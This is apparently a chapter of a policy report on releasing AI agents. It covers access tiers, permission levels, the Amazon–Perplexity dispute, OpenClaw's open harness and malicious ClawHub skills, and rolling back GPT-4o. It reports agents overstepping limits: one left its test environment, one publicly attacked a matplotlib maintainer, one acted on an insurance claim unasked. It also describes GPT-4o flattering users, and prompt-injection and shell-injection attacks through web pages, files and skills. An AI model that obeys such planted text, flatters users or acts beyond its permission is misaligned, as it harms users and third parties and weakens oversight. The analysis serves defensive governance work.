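| AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Identity and use, with stricter checks as ability rises | Substantial ability, below the frontier |
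| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations with an approved purpose | Identity, full logs and the system's origin | The most capable systems, never as a public download |

Toh and Jain rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest of the four ratings decides the tier, so a company can't get a powerful system into the lowest tier by calling it educational. They want an independent body to certify the ratings, because self-rating by developers is fast but unverified, and regulators are slow to set legal thresholds, which are also imprecise.

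The highest-rating rule gives odd results for agents. Toh and Jain put any system offered for autonomous operation in the top tier. OpenAI's dots are always on and start subagents, which also puts them at the top of the autonomy scale. Under the scheme, only vetted organisations should have them, yet OpenAI sells them to ordinary adult subscribers. It seems more likely that the scheme is too coarse than that OpenAI is reckless, because the scheme treats a dot that only reads its owner's calendar like one that runs a company's payroll.

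Identity checks deter people who would misuse a model under their own name, and they give investigators someone to ask when something goes wrong. They would also have helped Hugging Face in July, when two of Anthropic's models refused to read the logs of an attack on the company. A tier for verified defenders could have provided a model that would read them, but only if Hugging Face had applied before the attack, because a company dealing with intruders has little time to complete an application.

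An identity check establishes only who opened the account. It can't show that the same person is still using the account months later, or that this person understands what an agent does with a standing permission. It also provides no information about the strangers whose emails and web pages the agent will read.

### Separating capability from permission

Organisations have long distinguished what employees can do from what they are allowed to do. A junior accountant might know how to make a large transfer but still need a signature for it. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at the oil company ExxonMobil, apply this distinction to agents there. They rate each agent separately on technical capability (C1 to C5) and allowed autonomy (A1 to A5).

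| Allowed autonomy | What the agent may do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Perform a single task when someone calls it | Carry out the work, using the agent as a tool |
| A2 | Give advice | Decide and act |
| A3 | Carry out tasks of several steps, with approval, a way to reverse each action, or some means of limiting the damage | Supervise |
| A4 | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, including by actions that may be irreversible | Set the goal and limits, and deal with exceptions |
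| A5 | Make and carry out decisions under a general policy | Write the policy |

A reviewer starts with capability, which sets the highest level an agent can have. An agent at C3 can go no higher than A3, because it isn't good enough to work from a bare goal. The reviewer then asks whether the risk is acceptable at a given level, considering what the agent could damage, whether anyone could undo the damage, and who would answer for it. If the risk is too high, the reviewer lowers the level. An agent that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign.

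Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, and they deliberately kept one of their own highly capable agents, which does data engineering, below the highest level it could reach. They also insist that the same level can be safe in one job and dangerous in another. For example, a coding agent that saves its changes in a version-control system is fairly easy to correct, while an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant is not.

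For example, an agent that pays a company's suppliers can read an invoice, match it to an order, look up the supplier's bank account and instruct the bank. Since it can plan and finish the job when given a goal, it is at C4, and the company may choose any level up to A4.

At A3, the agent prepares each payment and a clerk approves it. At A4, the agent uses the same model but pays by itself within limits the company has set. It may pay only suppliers already on file, at the account on file, up to $5,000 per payment and $20,000 per supplier per week.

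Suppose the agent handles 200 invoices a day, worth $2,000 each on average, and wrongly decides to pay one in a thousand. At A4, the company makes a wrong payment every five days, at an average cost of $400 a day. At A3, a clerk who catches nine in ten of these errors lets one through every 50 days, so the cost falls to $40 a day. But the clerk spends a minute on each invoice, or three hours and 20 minutes a day, which costs about $167 at $50 an hour. The total of $207 is well below $400, so the company should stay at A3.

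The answer changes if the agent makes fewer errors. At an error rate of *e*, the clerk's approvals save 0.9 × *e* × 200 × $2,000, or $360,000 × *e*, a day. That equals the clerk's daily cost of $167 when *e* is about one in 2,200. Below that rate, approval costs more than it saves, and the company has a reason to move the agent to A4.

These figures hold only if errors are accidental. A dishonest supplier who discovers that the agent accepts invoices for work nobody did will send more of them, and the average error rate is then a poor guide to the company's losses. At A4, the weekly limit caps the loss to that supplier at $20,000. At A3, without any limit, a tired clerk might approve a single fake invoice for $75,000. So A4 with tight limits can have a smaller worst-case loss than A3 without them, even though A4 is more autonomous.

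The obvious solution is to let the agent pay small invoices alone but require approval for large ones. It would then work at both A3 and A4 within the same hour. This departs from Zheng and colleagues, who choose one level for a whole application, but permission seems to depend more on the kind of action than on the agent.

Writing down a permission level also doesn't enforce it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no permission to leave their test environment. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating agents in companies, distinguishes evidence of compliance from control. A log can prove that an agent sent $75,000 without approval, but by then the money has gone. *CAGE-1* calls for software outside the agent to intercept each important action before it takes effect and check who authorised it, which policy applies and whether the evidence is current. If a check fails, the software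 holds, narrows or refuses the action.

### Muse and the limits of age, country and price

Consumer agents have simpler tiers. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026 for people aged 18 and over in the United States. According to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), users can message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp and ask for anything from a single email to help with starting a business. Muse then makes a plan and continues on its own, and it can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user. Meta emphasised that each agent runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the agent and its user's data separate from everyone else's.

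An age limit addresses some risks. Adults can generally make binding contracts, and a company that lets a 14-year-old's agent negotiate a purchase risks disputes over whether the deal is valid. Children may also be worse at judging what to share. But a hidden instruction on a web page works the same way whatever the user's age, and a 70-year-old with a pension has much more to lose than a teenager with a part-time job.

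A user's country is a better guide to which laws apply than to how much danger an agent poses. A company may reasonably start where it knows the rules and can offer support in the local language. But a country limit on Muse restricts only where its users are, and its actions can affect people elsewhere. An American's agent can send a misleading email to a landlord in Lyon, who can't get Muse and never agreed to deal with it. With a chatbot, by contrast, a country limit also keeps most of the effects in that country.

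OpenAI also restricted access by price when it launched dots on two expensive plans. This is a sensible way to limit the number of users in a first stage, and a payment card gives a rough idea of who the user is. But a subscription fee measures willingness to pay, and the people who pay most for an agent probably connect it to more valuable accounts, so an attacker would normally target a Pro user over a free one.

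The ratings that Toh and Jain use to assign a tier do not include age, country or price, which seems right. These are defensible ways to decide who gets an agent first, but poor ways to decide what it may do. For example, an agent should not be allowed unlimited purchases on the first day just because its user is a 30-year-old American on the top plan.

A developer could instead attach conditions to the permissions. A new user's agent might only read and draft for the first month, then make purchases up to $50, and then ask the user to set a higher limit. The developer would have to check that users weren't approving prompts without reading them, but the tiers would at least depend on what damage the agent can do.

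### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website's owner has its own interests, whatever the developer and the user have agreed. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been arguing over those interests in court since November 2025. The dispute concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, whose optional agent can shop for users logged in to Amazon.

Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the Comet browser launched that Perplexity's AI products could not enter the Amazon store, and repeated this afterwards. Browsers normally send each website a user-agent string, a label describing the software making the request. Perplexity chose not to send one that would show when a user had switched on Comet's agent, so Amazon could not readily recognise and block the agent. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) argued that identifying agents openly protects a site's right to monitor them and restrict those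 that harm its customers. It accused Perplexity of actively hiding what its agent was doing.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and its counterpart in California. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and obtained information, and that this caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The trial judge called it a close case but in March 2026 granted a preliminary injunction, an order that would have kept Comet's agent out while the case continued. An appeal court suspended the order and then cancelled it on 4 August.

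The appeal depended on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for a product, the agent takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser communicates with Amazon. Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for the three judges that the law punishes a person who accesses a computer, and that the agent is a tool, not a person. The opinion held that the customer had accessed Amazon's servers with the agent's help, and that Perplexity had not accessed them by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

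The judges were cautious for two further reasons. The law is mainly criminal, so they had to resolve any real ambiguity in Perplexity's favour. And if Perplexity was breaking in, shoppers who used Comet might be guilty of helping it. EFF, a digital rights group that had submitted a brief in the case, welcomed the decision as a sensible reading of the technology.

Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. Amazon said the agent might choose worse prices or delivery options, but the judges found this harm too indirect. Amazon also pointed to security risks, but only one of the risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that site wasn't Amazon's.

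The ruling looks right as an application of a hacking law to Comet, but it is a weak basis for a general norm because it depends on where the software runs. A dot's browser runs in the cloud, so its connection to Amazon does not start on the customer's laptop. A court might therefore find that OpenAI accessed the store, even though Amazon and the shopper would hardly notice the difference. Smith limited the decision to the facts before the court, which leaves such a case open, and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable for its agent's actions under other laws.

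Amazon asked a larger group of the court's judges to reconsider, arguing that the ruling should not dominate an area with so little case law, according to *Amazon Asks Ninth Circuit For En Banc Review* (Mealey's, 2026). *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. Comet could therefore keep shopping while the case continued.

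On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. Amazon says that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. The August ruling had left that option open because it did not affect Amazon's power to set terms of service for its own users.

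### A customer's permission and a shop's refusal

Amazon had begun to block Muse the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent was violating the conditions they had accepted. Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. The customers were adults in an eligible country and had told Muse to shop, but Muse's tiers did not account for a store refusing the agent.

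*Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon's stated concerns are security, privacy and transparency. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because Meta keeps them in secure storage where the agent can use them without reading them. Both statements may well be true. Storing a password where the model can't read it protects against prompt injections designed to extract it, but Meta still holds the login details for the customer's Amazon account.

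Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised recommendations on its pages. This is a commercial complaint more than a safety one, and Amazon has been selling its own agents since 2025. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. A shop as large as Amazon can make a rival's agent much less useful by refusing to serve it.

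Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which are supposed to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Perplexity compared its agent, Comet, to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a customer's address at checkout without anyone's permission. Neither comparison quite fits. A delivery app lists restaurants and sells their food to the public, whereas Comet works for one customer who already has an Amazon account. Unlike Safari, Comet also chooses the product.

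A reasonable norm would require agents to identify themselves and let site owners decide what identified agents may do. A shop could let them search but not buy, or buy but not change the delivery address. If an agent hides its identity, the shop can't make that choice, and the agent is harder to trace if it malfunctions and places the same order 400 times. But a shop could also use the label to exclude every competitor's agent, which gives developers a strong incentive not to identify theirs. Developers would be more willing if shops promised to treat all agents with the same safeguards equally, including the shops' own agents, though Amazon has no obvious reason to promise this.

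### An honest user and a hostile web page

Suppose a security analyst has passed OpenAI's identity check and uses an agent to look for flaws in a client's network. On one of the client's servers, the agent reads a file in which an intruder has hidden an instruction to attack a different company. The analyst is honest and has asked for nothing wrong, but if the agent obeys, the identity check will have made matters worse by unlocking the hacking skills the agent uses in the attack.

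Suppose, for illustration, that one applicant in 1,000 is a criminal who would use the agent to attack someone, and that over a year one honest user in 10,000 has an agent that attacks someone because it obeys a hidden instruction. Without vetting, about 11 users in 10,000 have an agent that attacks someone. If vetting excludes 99% of the criminals, that falls to about 1.1 in 10,000. About 90% of those users are honest, so stricter vetting would prevent very few more attacks.

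The analyst's agent needs a limit on its targets. Professional security testers normally get written consent from a system's owner before they attack it, and a developer could require the same for an agent. Software outside the model would have to hold the list of approved addresses and block traffic to any other address, even if a hidden instruction led the model to target it. Each attack would then be subject to checks on identity, permission and the owner's consent.

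### Agents that start other agents

A dot that plans a family holiday might start one subagent to compare flights, another to find a hotel and a third to write to the school. The user approved the dot's permissions but never dealt with the subagents. Toh and Jain treat the ability to start subagents as a mark of their highest level of autonomy. This is too crude, because the danger depends on what the subagents can do together, and three that can only read web pages add little risk.

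The natural rule is that a subagent may never have more permission than the agent that started it. This prevents the simplest abuse, in which an agent that can't send email creates one that can. But the rule isn't enough when use adds up across agents, as spending does. If an agent may spend $500 and gives ten subagents the same limit, they could spend $5,000 together without any of them exceeding its limit. The agent has to divide the $500 among them, or the payment system has to keep a single running total.

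Access to information is harder to divide among subagents. Suppose the flight subagent can read passport details but can't contact outsiders, and the school subagent can send email but can't open the passport file. Each looks safe alone, but if the first can pass a note to the second, a hidden instruction on a travel website could still cause them to email the passport number to an outsider. The developer has to check what the subagents can do together, including through unplanned channels such as the message board in OpenAI's July tests.

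Permissions can also last longer than the task. Sure uses "standing" to mean the authority that a user, agent or approver holds at a particular time. On that view, a subagent's right to use the passport file should end when the dot has booked the flight. If the subagent runs again a week later to check for a cheaper fare, it should have to get permission again.

### One administrator and five thousand employees

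Large organisations usually leave the settings to an administrator, so one person may decide for all 5,000 employees of a firm whether to connect its agents to its shared files. The developer has checked the firm, and the firm checked its employees when it hired them, but neither has considered whether a particular trainee should have an agent that can search every folder the trainee could in theory open.

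Many of those folders are probably open to everyone by mistake. This did little harm while nobody had time to look through them, but an agent that searches for "salary" can find the wrong spreadsheet in seconds. Sure therefore argues that companies can't treat a user's access and an agent's access as interchangeable. A person with permission to read 100,000 documents will read a few hundred, but an agent that inherits that permission might read them all and then act on what it finds.

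Dots are now on by default for Enterprise customers, so an administrator can also grant rights by doing nothing. This may be convenient for firms that had already decided to use dots, but it also grants rights at firms that have made no decision. Because dots act on other people's systems, it would be safer for the developer to require an explicit choice, at least for permissions to send, spend and delete.

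Administrators can limit the damage by granting rights according to role. The finance team's agents might prepare payments, while the sales team's agents can't open the payment system. Administrators can also try a new permission on 50 people before extending it to the other 4,950. But an administrator can consent only for the firm. If an employee's agent logs in to a supplier's ordering site, the supplier may object, as Amazon did.

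### Is any of this new?

An experienced IT manager might see permissions for agents as ordinary access control, a subject for a security manual rather than a discussion of release norms. Companies have given accounts to software for decades, restricted those accounts to what each program needs, and required a second signature for large payments. Computer security also has an old name, the "confused deputy", for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing authority it legitimately holds.

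Much of this is correct, so companies can reuse tools that already work. The payment limits, the approved addresses and the shared $500 budget are all conventional controls. A developer who ignores them and relies on better instructions to the model is making a mistake that the IT manager would have avoided.

Conventional access control is weaker when each step is allowed but the combination is wrong. It can establish that an account may read a customer file and send email, but it can't easily establish that a particular email should not contain that file. With older software, a programmer decided in advance which data went into which message, so the company could review the program once. An agent decides as it works, partly based on text from strangers. Sure gives examples of agents that cause harm without breaking into anything, such as a purchasing agent that picks the right supplier but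 acts on the wrong person's authority, and an IT agent that fixes a fault quickly but exposes sensitive data while doing so.

Access control also needs someone to manage it. ExxonMobil has trained risk advisers and a review process for its AI projects. A person who connects a dot to a mailbox and a bank card at home has neither, and mostly relies on OpenAI's default permissions. The developer is in effect the IT department for millions of households, so deciding which actions need approval, and which approvals a user may switch off, is part of deciding to release the agent.

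## Agents published as open code

When a household relies on OpenAI's default permissions, OpenAI can tighten them for all its agents at once. Many agents have no company that can do this. A programmer publishes a harness as open code, an AI company sells access to a model or publishes its weights, and a user connects the two at home and adds a mailbox. The programmer and the company each released a component, but nobody decided to launch the agent. The agent also has no single place on Solaiman's gradient of release, because the harness is fully open while the model may be hosted or downloadable.

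### How OpenClaw spread

The best-known harness of this kind is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published in late November 2025. He built the first version in about an hour, according to *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (Roytburg, 2026). It was originally called Clawdbot. After Anthropic, the maker of Claude, complained about the name, Steinberger changed it to Moltbot in January 2026 and to OpenClaw a few days later. The licence lets anyone copy, alter and sell the code.

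OpenClaw runs all day on the user's computer. A program called the Gateway connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram to the user's tools and to a language model. By default, the agent reads a checklist every 30 minutes to see whether it has anything to do. United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine* collects early stories from users. In one, an agent negotiated $4,200 off a car by email while its owner slept. In another, an agent contested an insurance company's refusal to pay, though its owner hadn't asked it to.

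GitHub users can give a project a star, roughly a bookmark. OpenClaw gained 196,000 stars and 600 contributors in less than three months, according to the software developer and blogger Willison (2026). By May, it had more than 360,000 stars and was the sixth most-starred project on the site, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Stars measure attention more than use. *Governance by Design* (2026) estimates that OpenClaw had over two million monthly users in March, but bases this on web traffic and download counts, so the true figure could be quite different.

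Unlike dots, OpenClaw was not released in stages, because anyone who found the code could get the whole agent on the first day. It also changed too fast for a pilot. In a post on the OpenClaw blog, the people who maintain the code count 106 releases in the 230 days before work on version 2.0 slowed the pace. At that rate, a 30-day pilot would have covered about 14 versions.

### Commands without confirmation

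OpenClaw's maintainers advise users in their security guide to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence. This is a staged release in which each stage adds permissions, but each user has to carry it out alone, on one agent.

As of May 2026, a new agent could by default run commands on its owner's computer without asking. In their guide, the maintainers called this choice "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). The guide also includes a strict configuration that blocks commands entirely and takes about a minute to set up, but users have to know that they want it.

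The maintainers give two reasons for the permissive default. They designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent, so a command from that person is not an attack. They also argue, in a post about OpenClaw's future security, that approval requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, so users turn them off within minutes.

Both points have some merit. But an agent that takes orders from one trusted person still reads emails and web pages written by strangers, and any of these may contain a prompt injection. If people ignore frequent approval requests, the agent should still ask, but less often. The maintainers seem to agree, since they are experimenting with approvals that depend on the task. Users of OpenAI's models can already have Auto-review check commands for them.

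Version 2.0, released on 30 August, improved one default. The installer now stops if it would put an agent on a network without requiring a login, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*. But as of September, commands still ran without confirmation, and the sandbox, a sealed-off area where a command can do less damage, was still off by default, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. The new default makes it harder for a stranger to log in to an agent, but an email that tricks the agent can still do about as much harm as before.

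### Flaws in the harness

OpenClaw's code is public, so outsiders can study its flaws in unusual detail. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories (notices of flaws) from 31 January to 15 April.

| Where the flaw was | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The Gateway | 121 | 25.7% |
| Code that receives messages from chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
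| The filter that decides which commands may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Code that carries out the model's tool requests | 69 | 14.7% |
| The sandbox | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plug-ins | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of these are ordinary programming mistakes. The chat-app code, for example, identified trusted senders by details that a sender could change. The command filter checked commands by their wording, so an attacker could get a forbidden command through by rewording it. As with Comet, both flaws were in the harness, not the model.

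The low count in the row for text the model reads is misleading, though, because the maintainers usually close prompt injection reports unless the attack also gets past another control. The count may therefore omit cases where an agent obeys a malicious email using only permissions it already has.

Steinberger thinks outsiders have exaggerated the danger. Between 10 January and 30 April, GitHub recorded 1,309 reports against OpenClaw, and the maintainers closed 746 of them as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. Steinberger mocks reports that merely complain that the agent runs commands, and many reports plausibly were worthless. But the maintainers wrote the definition of a valid report themselves, and they also published 535 advisories in those 110 days, almost five a day.

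Steinberger also objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. The researchers had switched off guardrails, given the agents administrator powers and broad access to commands, and used no sandbox. Steinberger complains that they presented this setup as what users get. The objection is fair about the guardrails and administrator powers but weaker about command access and the sandbox, because the default settings also let an agent run commands outside a sandbox.

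Badly configured agents were common. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying agents, cites reports from around late March that more than 500,000 OpenClaw installations were reachable from the Internet. Over 15,000 of them had known flaws that would let an attacker run code remotely.

The code has probably improved since then. The security company Trail of Bits audited it and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, none critical, as ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported in September. The maintainers fixed all that needed action. One lesson was that software for long-running agents has to keep checking permissions during a task, so that an agent loses access as soon as its owner withdraws it.

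### Skills from strangers

OpenClaw users can extend an agent with skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with code, for a particular job. Most come from ClawHub, a public registry. Skills run with the agent's permissions, so they are an obvious target for criminals.

The first large attack came within weeks of OpenClaw's rise. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes how twelve accounts uploaded at least 1,184 malicious skills, 677 of them from a single account. The attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated their own download counts. Once installed, the skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old to publish on ClawHub. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, was still reporting new cases in late June, including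 two skills that stole data from Macs.

ClawHub now scans skills, and its moderators can hold or quarantine a version or block its download, but the registry's size makes it hard to police. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) found that it grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in the 91 days to 22 June. About 85% of the skills they could read showed signs of using sensitive powers, such as running commands or reaching the network. Of all listings, 78% had neither a star nor a comment.

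Xiong and Zhang also checked ClawHub's three scanners against human judgement. Two reviewers examined 180 skills and marked those that deserved a closer look, a much lower bar than judging them malicious. The best scanner flagged 61% of these and the worst 22%. The sample came from a pool of only 276 skills that had not changed since March, so the rates may not hold for the whole registry.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, 2026) lists 206 skill versions, out of 67,453, that ClawHub judged malicious. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus programs, had flagged 150 of them, while SkillSpector, Nvidia's scanner for risky agent behaviour, had flagged only 14. Removing everything that any scanner flags would catch more malware, but it would also remove many honest authors' skills. In one month, the maintainers handled about 460 appeals from people whose skills the scanners had wrongly marked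 as suspicious.

Honest authors can also publish skills with flaws that attackers can exploit. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, confirmed 315 skills on ClawHub in which text supplied by an agent could end up running as code. They then had a live agent use 200 skills that their scans had flagged, while it read content containing hidden instructions. The agent ran the attacker's command with 48.5% of the 200 skills, but the command reached a flaw in the skill itself with only 5.0% of the 200.

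In most of the other cases, the skill was not at fault. Suppose a travel skill needs a city's name, and an attacker has put a command where a web page should name the city. The agent copies the command into the line that starts the skill. The computer's shell, which interprets typed commands, then runs the attacker's command before the skill starts. Removing the travel skill from ClawHub would leave this problem in place for every other skill. Li and colleagues recommend that harnesses stop passing such text through a shell, a change that only a harness's maintainers can make for all its users.

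### Anthropic changes its terms

A user who connects OpenClaw to a hosted model also depends on that model's provider. On 4 April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting Pro and Max subscribers use their flat-rate allowance with third-party harnesses, starting with OpenClaw. VPNCentral's *Anthropic ends Claude subscription access for OpenClaw and other third-party tools* reports that subscribers could still pay for the extra use or switch to the API. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* gives a first-hand cost of $25 to $50 a day after the change, or $750 to $1,500 a month.

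Anthropic partly reversed the change in May by giving subscribers a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses. Meanwhile, OpenAI was trying to attract the customers Anthropic had annoyed, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

The episode shows that a provider can restrict every agent that combines its model with a particular harness, even if it does not control the harness. But in its email to customers, Anthropic cited limited capacity and the needs of its own products, not safety, and the new terms affected careful users as much as careless ones. A provider dealing with one dangerous agent would do better to suspend the account behind it. The provider would have to recognise the danger from the requests that reach the model, since it cannot see everything that happens on the user's computer.

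A suspended user can also switch models, since OpenClaw works with Claude, GPT and models on the user's own machine. Suwansathit and colleagues note that users can do this without changing the rest of the agent. If providers are strict, some of their riskiest users will presumably move to downloaded models, which no provider can switch off.

### Who can still act

How much anyone else can do about a badly behaved agent depends on what its user has combined.

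| The user's combination | Model provider | Harness maintainers | Skill registry | User and websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with a hosted closed model | Suspend the account, cap its use or change the terms | Change defaults and issue patches | Block downloads | Stop the agent, or block it from a site |
| OpenClaw with an open model rented from a cloud company | That company can suspend the account, but others may offer the same model | As above | As above | As above |
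| OpenClaw with a downloaded model | Nothing | As above | As above | As above |
| A private copy of the harness with a downloaded model and skills from elsewhere | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | As above |

Even the maintainers' and registry's powers are weaker than the table suggests. A patch protects only those who install it. ClawHub can refuse to supply a bad skill, but users can still get it from GitHub or a file someone sends them. The maintainers accept this because people own their machines. An OpenClaw agent can also install skills or rewrite its own code, so after a few months it may no longer match anything the maintainers published.

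That leaves the user, who can stop an agent only after noticing a problem. In February, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When a volunteer maintainer closed the request, the agent published an attack on the maintainer. Willison asked people who run such agents not to let them do this, but an outsider could do little more than ask. Someone harmed by a dot can complain to OpenAI, but if the agent is home-made, they may not know who owns it or which model it uses.

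Websites can try to block an agent if they recognise it. Amazon found this hard with Comet, but it knew which company to sue. If Amazon's customers assembled their own agents, it would have to pursue those customers instead.

Governments have the same difficulty. In March, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw on office computers at government agencies, state-owned companies and banks. They gave the orders to these organisations because no company had launched the agent. At the same time, several Chinese local governments were promoting businesses built on OpenClaw. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, has published a paper on the subject with a section on OpenClaw's risks.

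### The case for open harnesses

Publishing a harness like OpenClaw has real benefits, despite its flaws. One is that outsiders could examine OpenClaw's code, count its vulnerabilities and test its skills without anyone's permission, which they can't do with dots. The long list of flaws above is the best evidence of this benefit, and some of OpenClaw's bad reputation comes from that scrutiny.

This benefit does not automatically extend to everything around the code. During Xiong and Zhang's study, the public archive of ClawHub's skills disappeared from GitHub, and the registry stopped showing the text of users' comments.

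OpenClaw also keeps its conversation records on the user's disk. The provider of a hosted model still receives whatever the agent sends it, but someone who runs a local model doesn't have to send messages to an AI company. Large open models need expensive hardware, so many people who want this privacy can't yet have it with a strong model.

The most important argument for open agents is about power. If a few companies supply all the agents, they decide what an agent may do, which shops it works with and how much it costs to use. These terms can change quickly, as Anthropic's customers found out in April. OpenClaw's maintainers present their project as an alternative to trusting a single company, model or provider.

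OpenClaw is only partly independent of the companies that support it. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February and runs a team there, although a foundation looks after OpenClaw. OpenAI also gives the project computing power and security tools, and Tencent pays for full-time maintainers. Still, if these companies pushed OpenClaw in a direction its users disliked, anyone could take the code and continue developing it without them, whereas customers of dots could only cancel their subscriptions.

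None of these benefits requires permissive defaults. The maintainers could publish the same code with the strict configuration switched on and let users add permissions one at a time. Users would keep their privacy and their choice of model, and researchers could still inspect everything. Some people would switch to full access immediately, but they would have to choose it. Strict defaults would make the project somewhat less convenient and perhaps less popular, but they are the closest an open harness can come to a staged release.

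### Three months behind

People who run an agent on downloaded weights have to accept a slightly weaker model. Sebastian Raschka (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was about six months behind. The gap was larger in hacking, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

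This delay works somewhat like an unplanned staged release. A new ability usually appears first in hosted models, whose providers can monitor its use and suspend accounts, and becomes available for download some months later. In the meantime, defenders can fix the systems it threatens. If the gap in hacking ability held for Claude Mythos Preview, the organisations that got it in April had until about October or November to make those fixes before criminals could download something similar.

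OpenAI could have stopped the GPT-2 release after any stage, but here different companies control the two stages, often in different countries. If the hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can warn everyone else but can't stop a competitor from publishing an equivalent.

The delay also does little to prevent everyday failures, because an agent running on a weaker model can still delete a mailbox. It may even make such failures more likely, since GPT-6 Astra resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor. If open models also lag in this resistance, which Raschka's scores do not establish, criminals will find agents that run on them less useful but easier to fool. Someone who replaces a hosted model with a downloaded one should therefore reduce the agent's permissions at the same time.

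## Rollback: restoring a version, stopping an agent, undoing its actions

In release norms, "rollback" roughly means that a developer withdraws a misbehaving version and restores the previous one. Someone who replaces an agent's hosted model with a downloaded one can similarly switch back. Restoring the earlier model fixes most problems with a chatbot, because the model is nearly the whole product. An agent also has a memory, a schedule and credentials, and restoring its model does not by itself reset these or undo the actions it has already taken.

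Suppose the agent arranging the trip to the Lisbon conference starts making bad bookings. "Rolling it back" could mean any of four operations, and performing one does not accomplish the other three.

| Operation | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier model | How the agent decides from now on | The hourly flight check, a false note in memory and the bad bookings |
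| Stop the running agent, with its subagents, schedule and credentials | What the agent can still do | The faulty model in other customers' agents, the false note and the bookings |
| Restore the agent's memory | What the agent has on record about its user and its past work | The model, any subagent still at work and the bookings, which the agent may now have no record of |
| Reverse its effects on the world | The bookings and payments | The model, memory and schedule, which may produce the same bookings tomorrow |

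Different people control whether a version is restored, an agent is stopped, or its actions are undone. Only a model's host can restore an earlier version for everyone. The user or an administrator normally stops a running agent. Undoing an action may depend on someone else. For example, if the agent booked a hotel room, a refund needs the hotel's cooperation.

### GPT-4o goes back a version

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It did well in automated tests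 and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

By Sunday the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT gives the model, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version of the model. This took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

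This rollback went about as well as a model rollback can, because OpenAI had kept the old version, every copy was on its own servers, and a chat can continue with a different model from one message to the next. But the faulty version was in use for up to five days, and restoring the old one could not undo anything users had done with ChatGPT's encouragement, such as quitting a job. OpenAI also found that a user's stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but it did not report any attempt to remove memories formed during those days.

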